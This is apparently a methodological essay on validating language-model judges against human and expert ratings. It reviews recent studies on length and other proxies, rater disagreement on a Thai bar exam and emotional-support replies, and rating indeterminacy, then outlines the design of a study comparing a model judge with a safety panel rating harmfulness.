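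Padding a sentence to make it longer was supposed to be one of the harmless edits. But the model that wrote the padding kept adding phrases such as "in practice" and "as is well known", which look like filler but make claims the evidence did not support. In a first batch of 46 padded sentences, most annotators thought one version overclaimed in 67% of cases. Better instructions did not solve the problem, but an automatic filter for such phrases reduced the figure to 11%.

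The annotators still disagreed about some of the cleaned-up edits. One thought that explaining a term, as in "aerosols, the artificially designed particles", changed what the sentence claimed, while the other two almost never thought so. Chen and colleagues dropped both types of edit that added length, so their figure for edit invariance does not measure the effect of length, the proxy that most worries users of judges.

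Every controlled-edit experiment relies on someone's idea of quality to decide which edits leave quality unchanged, and people who disagree about the construct will disagree about which edits are harmless. Unlike a disagreement over ordinary ratings, however, this one concerns a specific change to a specific sentence, which people can discuss.

### Padding, misspelling and off-topic answers

*Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) tests how an automated scoring system responds to length and spelling. Students read about a workplace or classroom conflict and write what they would do. The system scores their answers from 1 to 5 on skills such as collaboration. It uses GPT-5 models to find relevant features in each answer and a regression, trained on human ratings, to weight them. Spelling and style are not part of the construct, so the task is a good test of whether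 a model can ignore them.

Walsh and Ivan altered 545 answers in various ways and scored them again.

| Change to the answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| Whole answer repeated | 2.82 |
| Sentence added naming the skill being tested | 3.09 |
| Summary of the scenario added | 3.12 |
| Stock sentence about being respectful added | 3.28 |
| 30% of characters altered | 2.98 |
| 40% of characters altered | 2.24 |
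| Answer paired with another question on the same skill | 2.38 |
| Answer paired with a question on a different skill | 1.69 |

The system was largely robust to these edits. Adding a summary of the scenario made the answers 77% longer without raising the scores, and repeating the whole answer lowered them. In an earlier study that Walsh and Ivan cite, the same edit changed the scores of an older type of system by 0.93 points on a six-point scale. Random typing errors had little effect until they corrupted about a third of the characters.

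The last two rows of the table are a crude test of sensitivity. Scores fell a great deal when the answer belonged to another question, and more when that question was about another skill. But answers to a different question about the same skill still averaged 2.38, and only 13% of them received the lowest score. The system seems to give credit for signs of collaboration even when they have little to do with the situation described.

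The results for reading level are less reassuring than Walsh and Ivan suggest. They had a language model rewrite the answers in simpler or more complex English and found negligible differences between versions up to about six school grades apart. But over the whole range, the average score rose from 2.89 for the simplest version to 3.22 for the most complex, a difference of nearly 0.3 standard deviations, which is larger than the effect of the stock sentence. The system may give slightly higher scores to sophisticated English, or the simplest versions, which were also the shortest, may have lost some content.

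The stock sentence is also ambiguous because it describes a respectful and non-judgmental approach, which could deserve some credit in a test of interpersonal skills. The spread of scores fell from 1.17 to 1.02 when every answer included the sentence, more than with the other additions, so weak answers probably gained the most. A student who memorised it might therefore gain more than the average of 0.17 points.

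Nobody asked people to rate the altered answers, so the study can't show whether the system ignores these features more or less than people do. An experiment by Choi and Cho (2018), which Walsh and Ivan cite, gives some reason to expect a difference. Trained raters scored texts with spelling errors quite differently from texts without them. If people do the same on this test, ignoring spelling will make a system agree with them less on badly spelled answers but measure collaboration better.

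Both researchers work for the company that administers the test, and they studied only this one system. Their findings show that a language-model scorer can be robust to crude padding, so not all such systems score by word count. The findings are not evidence about judges that assign scores directly from a short prompt.

### Labels that a simple classifier can predict

Anyone validating a judge against trusted labels should know how well a much simpler method could predict those labels. Chen and colleagues trained classifiers to pick the preferred answer in four public datasets of answer pairs. Each classifier used only an answer's length, counts of features such as digits and punctuation, or short character strings. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

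| Set | Source of the preference | Best classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | Built into the pair | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | Built into the pair | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | Built into the pair | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 67.4% |

By these figures, a judge that matches 75% of the MT-Bench votes is 25 points better than chance but less than 8 points better than a classifier that never assesses whether an answer is correct.

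Attempts to remove one proxy can also create another. RewardBench required the preferred answers to be no longer than the rejected ones, apparently to stop judges from succeeding by choosing long answers. As a result, always choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench, which includes each answer in three styles, was the hardest set to predict.

The human votes are the most interesting case because they were the easiest to predict. People may have voted partly for length or formatting, in which case a judge that does the same shares their proxy. Or the better answers may also have differed in length or formatting. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which is true. The classifiers also use some content, since strings of up to five characters include many whole words. And a cue that works in one set may not work in another. Only two pairings of sets had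 compatible labels, and in both, a classifier trained on one set did much worse on the other.

### Whether a judge uses the cue

A judge can ignore a cue that predicts the label. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested whether cues predict the labels and whether judges use those cues, on benchmarks in which a judge reads the log of an AI agent's failed run and identifies the step that caused the failure. For one benchmark, Who&When Pro, the developers created failures by instructing an agent to make an error at a chosen step.

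In the 311 logs from a text-game agent, this procedure left an accidental clue, because the agent's reasoning appears in the log up to the inserted error and then stops. Choosing the last step with any reasoning therefore identifies the faulty step in 310 logs. A classifier that examines each step separately found it in all 311, while GPT-4.1, given the whole log, found it in only 58.8%.

To see whether judges relied on the clue, Xu and Gao filled the empty steps after the error with plausible reasoning. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by 4.2 points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 9.0. Before the edit, the two models had correctly chosen the last step with reasoning a total of 361 times. None of those answers moved to the new last step after the edit, so these judges had not been following the clue, even though it was available.

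Judges that the researchers trained on the benchmark's labels behaved very differently. Two small models, each trained twice, scored between 99.7% and 100% on the original logs. Their scores fell by 31 to 99 points on logs with the extra reasoning. The added text alone explains little of this, because the step-by-step classifier, which has no access to the clue, lost only 9 points.

This is the clearest experimental case so far of a judge that matches the reference labels almost perfectly for the wrong reason. It also suggests a risk that a judge trained on expert ratings will learn whatever predicts those ratings most easily. But the labels here record where the developers inserted an error, and expert ratings are unlikely to contain a clue this strong.

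The same audit includes a case where two systems had equal accuracy but different abilities. On AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes inserted errors with natural ones, GPT-4.1 and a classifier limited to the words of a single turn each identified 82 of 163 failures, but they had only 36 in common.

| Type of failure | Single-turn classifier | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted by the developers | 65.7% | 48.1% |
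| Natural | 20.0% | 54.5% |
| All | 50.3% | 50.3% |

The tie depends on two-thirds of the failures being artificial. On a third benchmark, Aegis, the choice of statistic creates a similar tie. Blaming every agent in a conversation scores 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, and GPT-4.1 scores 50.0%. If only a completely correct list counts, blaming every agent scores 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scores 20.7%.

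Xu and Gao note that they can't tell from their tests whether the text of a faulty step contains traces of how the developers inserted the error or states the mistake so plainly that a careful reader needs nothing else. In the second case, a judge that relies on that step alone is evaluating it properly.

### What outcomes can add

Researchers can also compare ratings with later outcomes, such as whether a pupil passed the next course or a customer bought something. These outcomes do not depend on the experts' opinions, so they could in principle show that the language model is right where the experts are wrong.

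Outside outcomes are less helpful for telling a construct from its proxy. The invented judge from the opening section measures only a proxy, but its scores correlate at 0.83 with the construct, compared with 0.77 for an expert's. Suppose an outcome correlates at 0.50 with the construct and has no other connection with the proxy or with the raters' errors. The judge's scores will then correlate with the outcome at about 0.41 and the expert's at 0.39, so the judge looks slightly better, as it did on agreement. In the new material, where the proxy no longer follows the construct closely, the figures would be 0.10 and 0.39. Outcomes therefore help most when they come from material in which the link between the suspected proxy and the construct has weakened.

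An outcome may also reward the proxy directly, for example if it is a grade from a teacher who likes long essays too.

### Rubric scores and sales

*Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model's scores with actual payments. The data came from a Chinese platform that sells matchmaking services to parents of unmarried adults. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60 conversations between human sales agents and customers on seven criteria, and 25 of those conversations had ended in a purchase.

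The weighted total had a Spearman correlation of 0.27 with purchase. Correlations for single criteria ranged from 0.02 for remembering earlier parts of the conversation to 0.37 for finding out what the customer needs, and the correlation for pacing was 0.35. With only 60 conversations, each figure is uncertain by about 0.25 in either direction. The researchers did not test whether the best criterion predicts purchase better than the total does.

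They argue that memory is irrelevant to sales, and that a human rater using the same rubric would have found the same. That may be true, but the judge could equally have scored memory badly, and no human expert scored the conversations. Testing whether experts and the judge measure the same construct would require scores from both, to see whether their ratings on each criterion relate to purchases in the same way.

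The direction of cause and effect is also unclear, because the judge read the customers' replies as well as the agents' messages. A customer who already wants to buy will answer questions willingly, which makes the agent look good at discovering needs. The researchers suggest scoring only the early part of each conversation and checking whether those scores still predict the purchase.

The pilot study shows that an outcome can mislead when human and AI agents are pooled. Across its 14 conversations, the three that ended in a deal had lower average scores than the rest (2.48 compared with 2.70), which made good conversation appear to hurt sales. All three deals came from human agents, while the AI agent scored well and sold nothing. In the main study, among human agents alone, successful conversations scored higher than unsuccessful ones (2.82 compared with 2.46).

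Purchase is a doubtful standard for the quality of these conversations. In a separate set of 30 successful conversations, half showed a loss of trust after the sale, and 43% included talk of a refund. The human agents routinely created urgency to close the deal. A judge that rewarded pressure might predict purchases better than one that rewarded honest advice, so a company that chose its judge by sales figures could pick the wrong one.

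### Models' descriptions of themselves

Outside variables can include things other than outcomes. If a judge and people measure the same construct, their ratings should correlate similarly with any other variable, apart from differences in reliability. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* allows this comparison. Each model described its own behaviour on a questionnaire. A panel of three judges then rated 2,500 of the models' answers to everyday requests, and 151 crowd workers rated 300 of those answers.

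For responsiveness, a trait that covers adapting to users and engaging with them, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the people's, even though the judges' and people's ratings correlated at 0.59. The correlation between self-descriptions and judges' ratings remained after controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks. One possible explanation is that language models learned a shared idea of how a helpful assistant sounds during training, and that this idea affects both how they describe themselves and how they rate others.

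The evidence for this is weak. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 has a p-value of 0.04 in a single test, with no correction for the five traits in the study. Averaged over all five traits, the self-descriptions correlated about as weakly with the judges' ratings (0.13) as with the people's (0.09). The finding also weakened when the researcher, Juan Manuel Contreras, corrected an error in the questionnaire scoring. With only 25 models, he could not rule out that one common factor underlies all three measures of responsiveness.

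Unreliable human ratings explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it. People's average ratings of responsiveness had a reliability of 0.47. Correcting for random error in those ratings would raise the correlation from 0.18 to about 0.26, which is still well below 0.53.

The judges' ratings of how verbose a model is correlated at 0.87 with the average word count of its answers, while people's ratings correlated at only 0.44. Contreras concludes that the judges' ratings are almost reducible to length and that people give it only moderate weight.

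Most of this contrast could come from noise. The people's verbosity ratings had a reliability of 0.31. Correcting for this raises their correlation with length from 0.44 to 0.44 / √0.31, or about 0.79, which is close to the judges' 0.87. With 25 models, the remaining gap could easily be due to chance. People may therefore rely on length nearly as much as the judges do, but less consistently.

Even a correlation of 0.87 would not prove that the judges use length as a proxy, because the questionnaire defines verbosity as unrequested elaboration, such as disclaimers and offers of further help, which also makes answers longer. Both groups could instead rate answers that are long because the question demands it and equally long answers full of unrequested extras. Their ratings would show whether either group can distinguish verbosity from length.

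## What if the experts do not share one construct?

Correcting people's verbosity ratings for unreliability, as above, treats disagreement between people as random error. But people may also disagree because they are rating different things, and then there is no single human standard for a judge to match. Researchers should check whether the experts are rating the same thing before comparing a judge with them as a group.

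### Why experts disagree

Two experts may give an essay different marks because one of them misread it, because one is stricter, or because they understand the criterion differently. Strictness is the easiest to recognise, because it doesn't change how an expert ranks the essays. Errors and differing interpretations both lower the correlation between experts, so they are harder to tell apart.

Two experts' marks might correlate at 0.50 because both experts assess the same property, each with a reliability of 0.50. The same correlation would arise if each had a reliability of 0.80 but they assessed slightly different properties that correlate at 0.625. To find out which is the case, the researcher can ask the experts to mark some of the essays again after they have forgotten their original marks. Each expert's new marks would correlate with the old ones at only 0.50 if the experts make many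 errors, and at 0.80 if they consistently apply different interpretations.

If the rubric has several criteria, the researcher can also run the paired invariance test on the experts alone, and pool their ratings only if they pass and their factors correlate at close to 1. Otherwise, the panel's average may mix different properties. For example, if half of a large panel rates one property, half rates another, and the two properties correlate at 0.4, a judge that perfectly measured one of them would correlate at 0.84 with the panel's average. A judge that measured an even blend of the two, which no expert is rating, would correlate at 1.

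With many raters, a researcher can look for such groups using a *latent class* model, which assumes that each rater belongs to one of a few unobserved classes, each with its own intercepts and loadings. The researcher then checks whether two classes explain the ratings enough better than one to justify the extra parameters. The 11,143 people in the hate speech collection might be enough for this, but a panel of three experts is far too small. The classes may differ only in strictness, so it also helps to check whether they rank the responses differently.

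### One strict examiner in Thailand

An incomplete rubric can lead well-trained experts to disagree. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three qualified examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar exam, using the same questions, reference answers and official grading regulation. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among the three models the researchers studied most closely (Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro).

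Most of the gap comes from three answers to one question about company law. In each, the candidate reached the right conclusion but did not name the section of the code that decides the case. The regulation gives 0 to 1 points for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 for one with good reasoning, but has no rule for an answer that doesn't cite the deciding section.

| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Average of examiners | Average of three judges |
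|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed answer 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| Disputed answer 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Disputed answer 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Average of the other 12 | 5.5 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 6.1 |

General strictness can't explain examiner A's marks. A marked about 0.7 points below the other two on the 12 undisputed answers, but about 5.6 points below them on these three. Random error is also unlikely, because A gave a very low mark all three times and each time treated the missing section as decisive. The examiners agreed about what the candidates had written, so their disagreement was over what counts as good reasoning.

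Without the three disputed answers, alpha is 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the three judges, so the two panels are about equally consistent on the remaining answers. Judges also don't always agree with each other more than people do. Examiners B and C alone had an alpha of 0.76, while a group of 22 judges had 0.56.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues report that those 22 judges sided with B and C on the disputed answers, and that no judge reproduced A's reading. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest, with marks of 0.5, 1 and 5.5. The second finding is solid, but the first uses a generous threshold, counting any judge that averaged at least 5 on the disputed answers as siding with B and C. B and C gave these answers between 6 and 8, and only 16 of the 26 judges averaged in that range. On the first disputed answer, the three main judges gave 5.5, 6 and 5.5, which is close to the examiners' average but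 not to any one examiner's mark. They rated the reasoning acceptable, which was a third reading of the regulation.

A judge can look much better or worse depending on which examiner it is compared with. Akarajaradwong and colleagues note that a judge's correlation with the examiner varied by up to 0.25 depending on whose marks they used. Those figures come from marks on whole questions, and each examiner had marked a different question, so the questions may account for some of the variation. The 15 answers the examiners had in common allow a cleaner comparison, and there the range was sometimes wider. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, had a correlation of 0.75 with examiner C but only 0.25 with examiner A. A researcher would have picked Kimi K2.6 as the best judge using A's marks, but GPT-5.5 Pro using B's. With only 15 answers, though, these correlations are very uncertain.

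The researchers warn that anyone who picks the judge that agrees best with a panel will get the majority's reading. That seems right, but three examiners are too few to show which reading most of the profession holds. If examiners were evenly divided, 37.5% of random panels of three would contain exactly one strict examiner. The study also doesn't show whether the judges can apply A's reading. Nobody told them to, and adding a sentence about missing sections to the regulation might have been enough to make them do so.

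### Experts, judges and lay people on emotional support

Experts can share an understanding of some criteria but not others. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) examines replies that a language model wrote to distressed people on Reddit. The ratings cover how far each reply comforts the person (Soothe), offers another way of seeing the situation (Reframe), and agrees with the person's account of who or what is to blame (Endorse). Two clinically trained raters and two model judges, Qwen 3.8 Max and Claude Sonnet 5, scored the same 60 replies. In a separate study, 94 lay people rated a pool of 90 replies that included these 60.

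| Agreement | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and expert | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Each judge and the experts' average | 0.67–0.72 | 0.65–0.71 | 0.63–0.65 |
| The same, corrected for disagreement between experts | 0.71–0.76 | 0.72–0.79 | 0.83–0.86 |
| Lay person and lay person | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

The figures are weighted kappas, except those for lay people, which are intraclass correlations. On Endorse, the judges agree with the experts' average more closely than the experts agree with each other. Chi and colleagues caution that this does not mean the judges outperform the experts, because averaging two ratings removes some of the noise in each.

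The third row of the table gives an estimate of how closely the judges would match the average of a very large panel of such experts, treating kappa as if it were a correlation. For Endorse, two experts who correlate at 0.40 have an average with a reliability of 2 × 0.40 / 1.40, or 0.57, and 0.65 / √0.57 is 0.86. The correction reverses the order of the criteria, so the judges now seem to match the experts best on Endorse, where the experts agreed least. This result is fragile, because the 95% interval for the experts' kappa on Endorse runs from 0.04 to 0.64, and at 0.64 the advantage disappears. The researchers also chose the replies to cover a wide range of one judge's Endorse scores, which tends to raise agreement on that criterion.

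Even a reliable figure of 0.86 would not show whether the ratings measure a single construct. If the two experts consistently interpret endorsement differently, the judges may be following an average of the two interpretations, as some judges did in the bar exam.

Lay people had particular trouble with Endorse. A majority vote of about three lay raters detected 18 of the 30 instances that both experts had marked. Noise is enough to explain their low agreement with the experts, so it doesn't show that lay people have a different idea of endorsement. Even if lay people and experts measured exactly the same thing, lay ratings this unreliable, averaged over three people, should correlate at only about 0.34 with the experts' average. The actual correlation was 0.41.

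Lay people, however, rated how helpful the replies were, which is a different question. They found replies written in the role of a friend about as helpful as those written in the role of a therapist (2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4), although across the full set of about 9,000 replies, the friend replies contained more endorsement and less reframing. A judge could therefore match lay people's helpfulness ratings perfectly and still be a poor measure of endorsement.

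### When one person would accept several ratings

An examiner who gives an answer a 7 might also think a 5 is defensible, though the discussion so far has assumed that each rater has one opinion about each response. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *rating indeterminacy* for cases in which a rater considers more than one rating correct because the instructions are vague or context is missing. Most studies force the rater to choose one rating.

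Forcing a choice discards information. Suppose 100 people label a comment as toxic or not toxic, with these opinions:

| Opinion | Comment 1 | Comment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only "toxic" is reasonable | 20 | 35 |
| Both labels are reasonable | 30 | 0 |
| Only "not toxic" is reasonable | 50 | 65 |

If the 30 people who accept both labels split evenly when they have to choose, each comment gets 35 votes for "toxic". But 50 people consider "toxic" a reasonable label for comment 1, and only 35 do for comment 2. A website that removes comments when at least 40% of people consider that label reasonable should remove only comment 1, but it cannot tell the two comments apart from the votes. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices identify the underlying opinions only if the instructions fully specify what to do when several ratings seem right, for example by adding a "maybe" option for exactly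 those cases.

This can distort the choice of a judge. A judge might agree exactly with people about which labels are reasonable for comment 1, but always choose "not toxic" when both are. Its forced choices would then be "toxic" only 20% of the time, compared with 35% for people. It would look worse than a judge that never rates both labels as reasonable but happens to answer "toxic" 35% of the time.

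Guerdan and colleagues tested eight models, all now old, on 11 rating tasks. The models differed greatly in how they handled items where more than one rating could be acceptable. When rating the fluency of summaries, the estimated probability that a model that chose the negative rating would also accept the positive one ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. In the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first for agreement with people's forced choices and Mistral Small ranked seventh, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions about which outputs to block were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were.

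That 30% depends on an assumption about how often people would have accepted a second rating, because the datasets contained only their forced choices. The researchers repeated the analysis for a range of assumptions. Choosing judges by the best forced-choice statistic worked almost as well as using the researchers' own measure until the assumed probability of accepting a second rating reached about 0.2 to 0.3. It would be worth measuring where people fall in this range, and researchers could also ask the Thai examiners whether they would have accepted a second mark. If A would have accepted a 7 and B a 1, they differ much less about good legal reasoning than their marks suggest.

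### Which safety research is worth doing?

AI developers hope that language models will take over parts of AI safety research, including the choice of which projects to pursue. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) introduces a benchmark for that choice. Ten safety researchers scored 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, with four researchers to each proposal. They then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale and reported strong confidence.

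The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as that researcher 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Most other models were close to the 50% expected from guessing. The lowest score was about 41%, but with 92 pairs, a model that guesses will often score between 40% and 60%, so a score below 50% does not necessarily mean that a model prefers worse proposals.

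The 77% figure comes from pairs selected for clear preferences. Before discussion and selection, researchers agreed on only 53% of pairs. Baig and colleagues attribute the rise to 68% to the combination of discussion and strong confidence. Discussion alone did not help, since agreement with researchers outside the discussion was 49% afterwards across all confidence levels. The improvement came entirely from the 65 of 353 comparisons judged with strong confidence. If most disagreements had been mistakes that discussion could correct, agreement should have risen more broadly.

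Transcripts of the discussions suggest why it didn't. Baig and colleagues had a language model sort the causes of disagreement. Misreading, confusing text and unfamiliarity with earlier work accounted for 32% of cases. Another 21% came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently, which is a disagreement about what makes a proposal good. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would generalise. They may share a construct and still give opposite ratings, because one expects an experiment to work and the other doesn't. Running the experiment might resolve that disagreement, but a second rating or a clearer rubric would not.

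One of Fable 5's failures looks like a difference in construct. Each proposal answered a question about a research problem, but under the rubric, raters were not supposed to focus on how well it did so. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Since its overall score was 60%, it must have been right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Noise would pull a score towards 50%, not well below it. When the researchers hid the question, models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs, which supports the idea that they had been rewarding proposals for answering it. Eighteen pairs is a small sample, but these results are better evidence of what the models were rating than the overall 60%.

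### What low agreement can show

A judge's agreement with experts means little without the experts' agreement with each other. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, found that a judge and dietitians preferred the same one of two answers 68% of the time. Suppose that one answer in each pair really is better, that every expert picks it with probability p, and that their errors are independent. Two experts then agree with probability

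a = p² + (1 − p)²

and a perfect judge agrees with an expert with probability p. If two dietitians agreed on 90% of pairs, a perfect judge would match a dietitian on 95%, and 68% would be poor. If they agreed on only 57%, a perfect judge would match one on 69%, and 68% would be excellent.

By the same formula, a perfect judge would score 87% on the selected TASTE pairs, well above Fable 5's score. On the unselected pairs, where researchers agreed 53% of the time, a perfect judge would score only 62%. A study would need about 130 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that judge from one that guesses.

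The formula assumes that there is a better answer. If each researcher instead has their own stable preference, the 53% agreement is how often those preferences coincide, and "a perfect judge" has no meaning until someone specifies whose preferences count. Low agreement could therefore mean that experts share a construct but measure it badly, or that they measure different constructs well. In either case, no single expert's ratings can be treated as an accurate measure of something they all share.

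Low agreement between a judge and people is ambiguous in the same way. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) therefore sorts models' choices between research directions into those that match the human authors' choice, those that consistently differ from it, and those that are unstable. Only a consistent difference is evidence that the model prefers something else.

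### Do experts define the construct or measure it?

A disagreement about the experts' authority underlies these problems. On one view, the experts define the construct. Good legal reasoning on a bar exam is then whatever qualified examiners accept as good reasoning, and a model that departs from their considered verdict is wrong. Baig and colleagues take a practical version of this view, writing that for tasks nobody can verify, "we have to use human judgment as ground truth".

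On the other view, experts are instruments for measuring something that exists apart from their opinions. Cronbach and Meehl treated a psychiatrist this way. Like any instrument, an expert can be faulty. A commenter on the forum LessWrong raised this kind of objection to *TASTE*, arguing that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, too little to form a considered opinion. The schedule allowed 90 minutes of reading and 60 of discussion for every 15 proposals, which averages ten minutes each.

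The two views give different meanings to the same failed invariance test.

| Result | If experts define the construct | If experts measure it |
|---|---|---|
| The experts are invariant, but the judge differs | The judge is wrong | Either side may be wrong |
| The experts are not invariant with each other | There are several constructs, and someone must choose | Some experts may be biased, and outside evidence may show which |
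| The judge matches one group of experts | It measures that group's construct | They may both be right, or share a bias |

Suppose a language model scores use of evidence half a point lower than the experts do on equally good essays. If good use of evidence is whatever the experts judge it to be, an engineer should add half a point to the model's scores. If the experts' ratings are only a measure of it and can be wrong, the model's lower scores may reflect invented quotations that the experts missed, and adding half a point would remove a real improvement.

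One problem with the first view is that it makes every bias the experts share part of the construct. If they all give extra credit for length, length is part of quality by definition. Defenders of the view can reply that the standard is what experts would conclude after reflection, and that most would withdraw the extra credit if someone pointed out the bias. This reply is reasonable, but it implies that experts' actual ratings are fallible evidence of what they would conclude.

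The second view is hard to apply when there is no fact for the experts to be wrong about. No outside evidence could show whether a candidate should lose one point or seven for a missing section of the code. The Bar Council could settle that by amending its regulation, but until it does, A and B are applying different standards and neither is mistaken.

It therefore seems a mistake to apply one view to a whole rubric. When safety researchers disagree about whether a technique will generalise, some of them are wrong, and a model that disagrees with all of them could be right. But if they disagree about how much novelty should count, a model can only match one person's priorities or another's, and the organisation using the ratings has to decide whose priorities the model should match.

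## How should a study of a model judge and an expert panel be designed?

Suppose a company wants to use a language model instead of its safety experts to rate how harmful its chatbot's answers are. The experts may mean different things by "harmful", so the study has to start with a definition the company is willing to defend.

### Harmfulness and its rivals

A workable definition is how much more likely serious injury becomes if the user acts on the answer. This covers both instructions for making a weapon and a canning recipe that omits the step that prevents botulism.

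The researchers then list other properties that could produce similar ratings. The obvious ones here are the sensitivity of the topic, offensive language, the amount of practical detail and the lack of a warning. For each property, they write down some answers that would be rated differently for that property than for harmfulness. For example, a judge that responds to how sensitive the topic is would give a high rating to an explanation of why nobody should mix bleach and ammonia, and a low one to the canning recipe.

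The company should also separate questions of fact from questions of priority. Experts can look up whether a recipe risks botulism, but the company has to decide how much a tiny risk of death should count against a useful answer. If the rubric doesn't state that decision, each expert will make their own.

### Criteria, scale and pilot

A factor model assumes that the criteria rise and fall together because they reflect one latent variable. The severity and probability of an injury would be poor criteria because they contribute to harmfulness separately, and an answer can easily be high on one and low on the other. Better criteria are signs of harmfulness, such as "someone could be seriously hurt by following this answer" or "a careful reviewer would block this answer". With six of these, the researchers can lose one or two and still fit the model. Two more criteria, about how sensitive the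 topic is, let the researchers check whether the judge's harmfulness ratings follow the experts' harmfulness ratings more closely than they follow topic ratings from either the judge or the experts.

Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, give a checklist for wording criteria. Each criterion should cover a single behaviour, contain no contradictions, be ratable from the conversation alone, describe high and low scores concretely, and make clear when it applies. They warn that a judge using a vague criterion such as "helpful and factual" may give a high score to a polished answer that invents a 60-day return period.

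Experts and judges should use the same scale. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences on four different scales, then converted the ratings to a scale from 1 to 7. Changing only the rating scale shifted a judge's average by up to 0.93 points. On a scale from −3 to 3, judges rated toxicity an average of 0.31 points higher than people did, probably because zero suggests "neutral" rather than the midpoint.

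The judge should also get the rubric in the same form as the experts. If it scores each criterion in a separate conversation while the experts fill in the whole rubric at once, the correlations between criteria may differ between the judge and the experts only because of the procedure. To measure the halo effect, the researchers can have the judge score each criterion in a separate conversation for a subset of answers.

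Researchers should first pilot the rubric and the prompt on about 50 separate answers, so that they can revise both without tuning them to the answers in the main study. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) recommends including both random and difficult cases in the pilot and reporting the criterion for ending the revisions.

### Answers that separate harmfulness from its proxies

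In most collections of test answers, harmful answers are mainly about sensitive topics. The table compares a collection like that with a sample in which harmful answers are no more likely than harmless ones to be about sensitive topics.

| Type of answer | Typical collection | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive topic, harmful | 90 | 100 |
| Sensitive topic, harmless | 60 | 100 |
| Ordinary topic, harmful | 10 | 100 |
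| Ordinary topic, harmless | 240 | 100 |

A judge that flags every sensitive topic classifies 82.5% of the items in the typical collection correctly, with a kappa of 0.60, but only half of those in the balanced sample, with a kappa of zero.

People outside the expert panel should sort the answers into the four types. If the researchers use the judge's scores to sort them, they may inflate its agreement with the experts. Harmfulness should also vary within each type, because correlations are low when all the answers are about equally harmful. The study also needs a random sample from real use, since agreement in the balanced sample doesn't show how often the judge will be right in practice.

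Researchers can also hold a proxy, such as answer length, constant by specifying it in the prompts. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a study of how precisely judges can tell chatbots apart, Anand (2026) found that an answer's length correlated with its score at 0.21 to 0.25 on prompts from three public benchmarks, but at −0.004 on prompts that specified format and length. The judges may still have preferred long answers, but the answers in the second set varied little in length. Fixing the length therefore keeps this proxy out of the scores, but researchers need answers of different lengths to find out whether a judge uses it.

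Some answers should also come in pairs that differ by one controlled edit, and the experts should rate both versions.

### Raters, versions and prompts

Every expert and every judge rates every answer, in random order and without seeing anyone else's ratings. The company needs only one judge, but including judges from several model families helps show whether the company's judge disagrees with the experts in ways specific to it or common among language models. Each expert also rates about 60 answers again some weeks later, which helps separate errors from stable differences in interpretation.

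The researchers fix and record the exact version of each model, since a new version can be much harsher or more lenient than the last. The company whose servers run the model seems to matter less. When Anand had the same model judge through two services, the difference was only 1.4% to 5.0% as large as the disagreement between different current models.

Technical faults can be mistaken for good or bad judging. When Anand first repeated the same judgments, the service returned a stored copy of the earlier reply 99.8% of the time, which would have made every judge look perfectly consistent. Some judges also returned empty replies because their output limit left no room for reasoning. In Zhu's *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), 30 of a judge's 210 replies could not be read as complete sets of verdicts. The judge made the right pass/fail decision on 93% of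 the remaining answers, but on only 80% of all 210 if the unreadable replies count as errors.

Running one prompt several times measures random variation in the model's output but not the effect of the wording. Zhu therefore proposes paraphrasing the instruction while keeping the criteria and the answers fixed. Three paraphrases are too few to estimate this effect reliably. In simulations with a true phrasing variance of 0.175, estimates from three phrasings had a standard deviation of 0.183. When the wording mainly shifts all scores up or down, the relative error of the estimate is about √(2 / (R − 1)) for R phrasings, so increasing R from three to nine would reduce the error from 100% to 50%. Using more phrasings adds little work, because only the model judges have to be rerun.

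### How many answers, experts and judges?

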